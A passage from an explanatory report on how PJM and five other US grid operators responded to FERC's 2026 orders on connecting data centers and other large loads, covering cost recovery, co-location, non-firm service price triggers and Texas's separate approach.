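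PJM can propose how to study a data center and what kinds of service to offer, but the transmission owners claim "exclusive and unilateral rights" over regional rates and rate design. When they asked for the pause, they told FERC they expected to file the standard cost recovery agreement, the rates for the new services and any financial penalties. They set themselves the same deadline as PJM, 16 November.

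PJM's members have less influence over the owners' part. Under the owners' agreement and PJM's tariff, the owners consult the Members Committee about a proposed change and then vote among themselves. The owners began such a consultation in April over a change to the rules for dividing the cost of new lines (PJM Transmission Owners, 2026). PJM posted a similar notice from the owners about large loads on 23 October, the same day as its own late drafts.

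This split affects whether the new services would be worth using. Suppose a data center developer could take 200 MW of non-firm service without needing a new line. PJM would decide when to cut the service, and the owners would propose the price. If the price were close to the firm rate, the developer would have little reason to accept the cuts, even if PJM had designed the service well. And if FERC accepted PJM's terms but rejected the owners' rates, PJM would have a service with no approved price.

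The owners' part also matters more to other customers, since the cost recovery agreement would determine who pays if a data center never opens. Among the owners, FirstEnergy has asked FERC to make data centers pay for their transmission connections, while ComEd's contracts guarantee payments at the ordinary rate without naming any upgrades. A joint proposal from the owners has to reconcile these approaches, and they may settle on a minimum payment too low to cover an expensive line.

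The two halves depend closely on each other, as the penalties show. PJM would suspend or end service, and the owners want to set the fines. Fines alone may not deter rich data center companies, so each kind of penalty may need the other to work well.

Silver Run's plans overlapped with both halves. The company expected to propose terms for cost recovery, along with a definition of a large load and study requirements, which PJM was also drafting. FERC could therefore receive competing versions of the same rule. An owner that made no section 205 filing still had to respond to the show cause order by 16 November.

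PJM says better cost data would let states bill large users for the upgrades they cause, but this would not address the ratepayer advocates' objection about regional lines.

### The co-location case since June

In the older co-location case, PJM is carrying out an existing FERC ruling. In April, FERC accepted PJM's procedures for new plants that serve co-located users but rejected its revised definition of "co-located load", according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). PJM had until 18 May to submit another definition.

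FERC's order of 18 June settled more of the terms. *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders* (Stanisz, 2026), a presentation by one of PJM's lawyers, lists several that affect existing power plants. Before a plant starts serving a co-located user that lacks ordinary network service, it must give up its capacity rights for any output it dedicates to that user. If a 1,000 MW plant dedicated 400 MW to such a data center, PJM could no longer count that 400 MW toward the region's supply. The plant also can't start serving the user until any upgrades, protection schemes and meters are in service.

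The owner of a plant can avoid arranging transmission service for a co-located data center by disconnecting the plant from the grid altogether. The plant and the data center would then run without backup from PJM, and the plant could not sell power to other customers.

FERC also settled how much demand a customer with its own generators can subtract before paying for transmission. National Law Review notes that the old rule didn't limit how much a customer could subtract at a single location. FERC accepted PJM's threshold of 50 MW but let larger users keep subtracting up to that amount. A factory that uses 120 MW and generates all of it on site could subtract 50 MW and would pay for transmission on the other 70 MW.

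PJM had 60 days to file the remaining changes but asked for more time on some of them. Constellation pressed for complete terms for the interim service by the original deadline, 17 August, and PJM agreed to provide them. On 14 August FERC (2026) extended the deadline to 16 November for the other changes in PJM's request and for everything the transmission owners had to file.

The interim service is therefore formally further along than the two permanent ones. But according to Stanisz, FERC agreed with PJM that customers have an "option to seek" it but no right to receive it. If PJM finds that the grid cannot reliably carry any more power before the upgrades are ready, the data center still has to wait.

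### What has not changed for a data center

A company that wants to connect a 500 MW data center in PJM still applies to the local utility under that utility's procedures. PJM has no queue for large users and learns about many of them from the utilities' demand forecasts. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) reports that 12 utilities presented their latest requests on 29 September. PJM has tightened its guidelines for judging which projects are likely to be built, but being included in the forecast does not give a data center a connection or a date for one.

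PJM's tariff still has no deadline for studying a large user and no standard cost recovery agreement. A data center that connects in the ordinary way cannot yet use the flexible services, and one that brings a power plant has no special route to a faster study. Data centers also do not have to bring a plant or accept cuts to their power.

The next deadline is 16 December, when answers to any responses to the show cause order are due. PJM's own plan has a separate comment period because it is a section 205 filing. PJM asked FERC to take comments for 60 days, which would end in mid-January 2027, and to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March, but FERC could choose different dates. PJM said it might improve the plan in the meantime.

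Even if FERC accepts the plan, the show cause case will not necessarily end. FERC has asked PJM and the owners to explain which of its preliminary findings each change would resolve, so it could close some parts of the case and keep others open. If FERC rejects the plan, it can restart the case and require PJM to respond, and the old tariff would remain in effect in the meantime.

FERC has encouraged PJM and the owners to choose an effective date that leaves time to make the changes and protects existing deals. A developer that signs with its utility this winter will probably sign under the old rules, and may keep those terms after the new rules take effect.

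## What the other five grid operators and the rest of the country have done

Like PJM, the other five grid operators did not defend their existing rules in August. FERC moved the response deadline to 16 November for PJM, MISO, NYISO, CAISO and ISO-NE, and to 20 November for SPP. All six operators then filed new rules under section 205 between 13 and 19 November, according to Gayed's *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026).

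The Federal Power Act normally requires 60 days' notice before a change in rates or terms takes effect, so the first decisions could come in mid-January 2027. They could come later if an operator asks for more time, as PJM did, or if FERC restarts the notice period by asking for missing information.

Several figures below for SPP, MISO and NYISO come from Gayed, an investment writer whose article recommends shares in a maker of gas turbines and grid equipment. The article draws on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, and its main figure for New England matches the grid operator's own summary.

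### SPP fills the gaps in its rules

SPP had the least to do because its study for large users, its process for paired power plants and its conditional non-firm service were already in force. FERC's remaining concerns included upgrade costs and co-location.

SPP responded with three filings on 18 and 19 November. One proposal would cap the amount the whole region pays for a large user's upgrades at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million cap would apply to every user of 50 MW or more. The per-megawatt cap would matter only for smaller users that SPP counts as large because they connect at 69 kilovolts or below.

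If a 500 MW data center needed $200 million of upgrades, the region would pay at most $25 million, and the data center's utility or customers in the local zone would pay the other $175 million. Customers several states away would therefore be better protected than in PJM, where Maryland is fighting over its share of the cost of lines built for data centers elsewhere. How much customers near the data center pay would depend on how SPP and its transmission owners divide the rest.

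SPP had also told FERC in July that it planned to file its Price Adaptive Load Service by 16 November, according to *Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads* (Runge and Czepiel, 2026), a memo by lawyers for New England's market participants. SPP's existing processes stay open to new applicants while FERC considers the package.

### MISO files in pieces

Data center capacity in MISO has grown by 43 percent a year since 2020. MISO had no date for new rules when FERC issued its order, but it was already working on several parts of them. A working group was drafting a definition of a large load, and another group was designing a connection process for power plants that send no electricity to the grid.

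State regulators in the region followed this work through their association, the Organization of MISO States (OMS). *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO EL26-70-000, June 18, 2026* (OMS, 2026) listed 31 July as the date for the rules on zero-injection plants to go to FERC, with reliability requirements for large users to follow in mid-August. It did not yet have dates for a joint study of users and plants, a non-firm service or filings by individual transmission owners. OMS also expected MISO and the owners to ask for the states' support when requesting a pause.

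MISO's reliability proposal distinguishes data centers from other large power users. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO defines a large load as one above 50 MW, and a "computational load" as a large load with at least 25 MW of information technology equipment. An 80 MW steel mill with a small server room would be a large load but not a computational load. MISO could then require data centers to stay connected during voltage dips without holding the mill to a standard written for computers.

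The joint study that MISO proposed in October would take 120 days, Howland reported, a third of the time PJM wants for its own. But only users above 200 MW would qualify.

MISO's filing of 16 November deals with speculative requests. It would charge a non-refundable application fee of $250,000, 25 times SPP's. A developer that applied for five sites and built on one would lose $1 million on the other four, a small sum for a company planning a data center that costs billions. MISO also proposed making customers pay for the upgrades they need even if the site is never built, which could discourage weak projects far more than the fee.

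FERC had suggested a minimum payment based on megawatts, which may not cover an expensive line. If MISO's obligation covers the actual cost of the upgrades, it would protect other customers better, but it would also make MISO a riskier place to start a project that might lose its tenant or building permit.

### NYISO moves its schedule forward

NYISO covers a single state, so it works with only one state commission. It shares the job of studying new power users with New York's transmission owners, as NYISO (2025) explained in its comments on Wright's proposal. According to Wilson and Li, NYISO had recognized problems with this process before the June order and issued a technical bulletin meant to streamline the system impact study, but it had not proposed any tariff changes.

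JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* lists NYISO's existing timetable, with talks on the general concepts from February to May 2026, a first proposal in June and July, draft tariff language from August and a filing in December. FERC's order arrived about halfway through. NYISO filed on 16 November, so the order brought the proposal for ordinary large users forward by a few weeks at most.

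FERC's order could affect co-location more. NYISO had not expected to file rules for co-located users until 2027, but FERC asked it to address them in the same case as the other issues. NYISO also has work to do on generation, and in July it expected to make a filing around March 2027, according to Runge and Czepiel.

New York is also addressing data center connections at the retail level. Governor Kathy Hochul has announced a program that will direct the state's Department of Public Service to make connections fast and predictable while protecting ratepayers from the cost of grid upgrades. A data center in New York may therefore face new state and federal rules in the same year.

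### CAISO works through its utilities

California was the hardest region to fit into FERC's outline. CAISO does not offer the standard transmission services that FERC wanted to adapt for flexible users, and it leaves new connections to its transmission owners.

CAISO asked for a pause, and its board approved a proposal on 28 October. The main new feature, a "flexible interim load interconnection" (California ISO, *CAISO Board advances new procedures for connecting large loads quickly and reliably*), would let a large user connect before its network upgrades are finished if it accepted enforceable limits on its demand. The limits would depend on grid conditions and end when the upgrades were complete.

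A data center would get much the same terms as under PJM's interim service, but they would apply to its connection rather than to its utility's transmission service. This could raise the question of who regulates a data center's own connection, which FERC left open in June.

The rest of the proposal relies on coordination with the utilities. CAISO would set procedures for sharing applications, studies, technical standards and operating requirements, so it learns about new users early enough to plan for them. A co-located power plant and data center would submit parallel applications. The board also approved a framework to prevent cost shifting. However, *FERC Issues Pivotal Show Cause Orders to Grid Operators*, a client update from the law firm Baker Botts, reports that FERC had acknowledged this problem may look different in California. CAISO filed its proposal on 16 November.

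### New England writes rules for data centers it does not have yet

A survey of transmission owners in New England found only two large projects in formal study, with a combined demand of at most 285 MW, according to ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026). PJM expects data centers to add about a hundred times as much by 2030. FERC was less worried about New England than about other regions, but still found that the region's tariff appeared unlawful without terms for large users.

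ISO New England and the transmission owners jointly asked for a 90-day pause, which FERC granted on 14 August. They filed their proposal on 13 November with the New England Power Pool, which represents companies in the region's market. In PJM, by contrast, the grid operator and the owners planned separate filings on different parts of the tariff.

New England's definition of a large load starts at 50 MW, as FERC suggested, but covers connections above 60 kilovolts instead of 69. A data center on a 69-kilovolt line would therefore count. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) gives the other main terms:

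- Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee of $50,000 and a study deposit of $150,000.
- The study would take 90 days, or longer if the site needs an electromagnetic study or belongs to a group of projects that planners have to study together.
- Large users could choose firm, interim or non-firm service.
- They could not subtract the output of their own generators from their demand.

The terms for firm service differ most from FERC's outline. A data center would get it only when all network upgrades were complete and someone had designated new generating capacity to serve it. ISO-NE calls this second condition "bring your own new capacity", and FERC's June order did not require it. According to ISO Newswire's *Update on ISO-NE compliance with FERC large and co-located loads order* (2026), ISO-NE announced the idea in its July report, along with a plan not to buy capacity for these users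 in the regional market.

A data center could still connect without bringing capacity, but only on interim or non-firm service. Interim service would last seven years or until the upgrades were in service, whichever came later. If a new line took three years, the data center would have another four years to arrange its capacity. Since ISO-NE would leave interim and non-firm users out of its capacity requirement, their demand should not push up the price everyone else pays for capacity.

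The terms are attractive to existing customers, but FERC may not readily accept them. In October it rejected PJM's plan to cut off new data centers that brought no capacity, partly because it appeared discriminatory. ISO-NE can argue that it is setting conditions for a service that customers choose, not imposing cuts on a class of retail users. A data center company can respond that it has no real choice if every other new customer gets firm service without building a power plant.

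The application and study process would start on 1 June 2027. ISO-NE expects to file the detailed rules on new capacity during 2027, according to its *Large Loads Integration Key Project*. Until then, developers will not know exactly which plants or batteries would qualify. The delay affects hardly anyone so far because the region has so few projects.

### How often non-firm users would lose power

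Four of the operators would require non-firm users to reduce demand when the wholesale price of electricity reaches a set level. According to Gayed, that level is $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in NYISO and $250 in ISO-NE.

Each location on these grids has its own wholesale price, which changes every few minutes and rises when local lines are crowded or supply is short. A price trigger therefore cuts demand when and where the grid is under strain. Developers can also look up past prices near a site to estimate how often they would have lost power. Clean energy groups had asked for that kind of estimate in PJM.

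In New England, prices now exceed $250 in about 1 percent of hours, or 88 hours a year. A 500 MW data center that shut down completely for all 88 hours would lose about 44,000 megawatt-hours, 1 percent of what it could use in a year. It would lose less if ISO-NE cut only part of its demand.

That estimate comes from a region with almost no large data centers. If several opened in the same area, they would raise local prices and face more cuts as a result. The 1 percent is also a regional figure, and prices at a particular site could be much higher or lower.

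The $25 trigger in SPP is harder to interpret because wholesale electricity often costs more than that in ordinary hours. If the trigger refers to the full local price, SPP could cut power to non-firm users so often that few data centers would want the service. It may instead refer to one part of the price, such as the added cost of congestion. The four figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing a region until a developer has checked what each tariff measures.

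### Utilities outside the six regions

In the Southeast and much of the West, a single utility usually owns the power plants, runs the transmission lines and sells electricity to retail customers. A data center developer applies to that utility, and no grid operator checks the utility's studies. FERC regulates transmission service at most investor-owned utilities there but has much less authority over federal power agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority.

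FERC issued no orders to these utilities in June. It encouraged them to file similar changes, as RMI notes, but set no deadline. A utility that is content with its own procedures has little reason to file, because FERC would then review those procedures and competitors could object to them. A utility has more reason to file if it wants to reassure data center investors or get its own version approved before FERC considers a broader rule.

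State regulators are unlikely to push for such filings. Commissions in Georgia, North Carolina and Arkansas were among the first to object to Wright's proposal, warning that it could disrupt processes that already worked, according to New Project Media. The November proposals would apply in Arkansas, where the largest utilities belong to MISO or SPP, but Georgia and most of North Carolina have no grid operator, and their procedures stay the same.

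Many Western utilities trade electricity in a market that CAISO runs but keep control of their own transmission lines and tariffs. CAISO's proposal would not change how those utilities study a data center.

FERC could still act in these regions. It left the docket for Wright's proposal, RM26-4, open "for further potential action". Foley & Lardner suggest FERC might return to it if the regional approach does not achieve what FERC wants. A national rule would bring back the delays Swett wanted to avoid and the legal question of how far FERC can regulate a utility serving its own retail customers over its own lines.

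More narrowly, FERC could open a section 206 case against a single utility, or a developer could start one by filing a complaint.

### How Texas differs

Texas did not have to divide the work between federal and state regulators because its Public Utility Commission oversees ERCOT, transmission rates and the companies that deliver power. The legislature can also set terms for large users directly, as it did in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which generally applies to new users of 75 MW or more.

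The law requires developers to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. FERC also suggested a fee and a disclosure rule, but only for the operators to consider. Texas also requires equipment that lets the grid operator cut off new large users in an emergency when it is already cutting power to other customers. These cuts are compulsory, unlike those under the flexible services in FERC's outline.

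Texas regulators had approved their new process by the end of the day FERC opened its six cases. They could move faster because they did not first have to prove an existing tariff unlawful or leave retail questions to someone else. But Senate Bill 6 did not quickly solve the problem of speculative demand. Nine months after it became law, ERCOT's queue held more than 410 GW, though regulators were still working out how to apply much of the law.

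### Where the six operators stand

The table shows where things stood in early December 2026. "Proposed" means an operator or its transmission owners have put forward terms that FERC has not approved. "Open" means FERC raised the issue in June and has not settled it.

| Operator and FERC case | Applications and studies | Upgrade costs | Co-location and customers' own generators | Flexible services | Generation for nearby users |
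|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM (EL26-67) | Proposed: joint study of about a year | Proposed: cost data for states; owners planned a standard payment agreement | Partly settled in the older case | Proposed: three services, with cuts within five minutes | Proposed: the same joint study |
| SPP (EL26-68) | In force: 90-day study. Open: alternatives to conventional upgrades, standard contract terms | Proposed: limit on what the region pays | Open | In force: conditional service. Proposed: cuts at $25/MWh | In force: 150-day process |
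| NYISO (EL26-69) | Proposed, slightly ahead of its own schedule | Open | Open; NYISO had planned rules for 2027 | Proposed: cuts at $200/MWh | Open |
| MISO (EL26-70) | Proposed: $250,000 fee, reliability requirements | Proposed: customers pay even if the site is never built | Open | Proposed: cuts at $100/MWh | Proposed: 120-day joint study for users above 200 MW |
| CAISO (EL26-71) | Proposed: shared procedures with utilities | Proposed: framework to prevent cost shifting | Proposed: parallel applications for user and plant | Proposed: interim connection with limits on demand | Open |
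| ISO-NE (EL26-72) | Proposed: 90-day study, starting June 2027 | Proposed | Proposed: no subtracting of on-site generation | Proposed: firm, interim and non-firm service, with cuts at $250/MWh | Proposed; detailed rules on new capacity to follow in 2027 |
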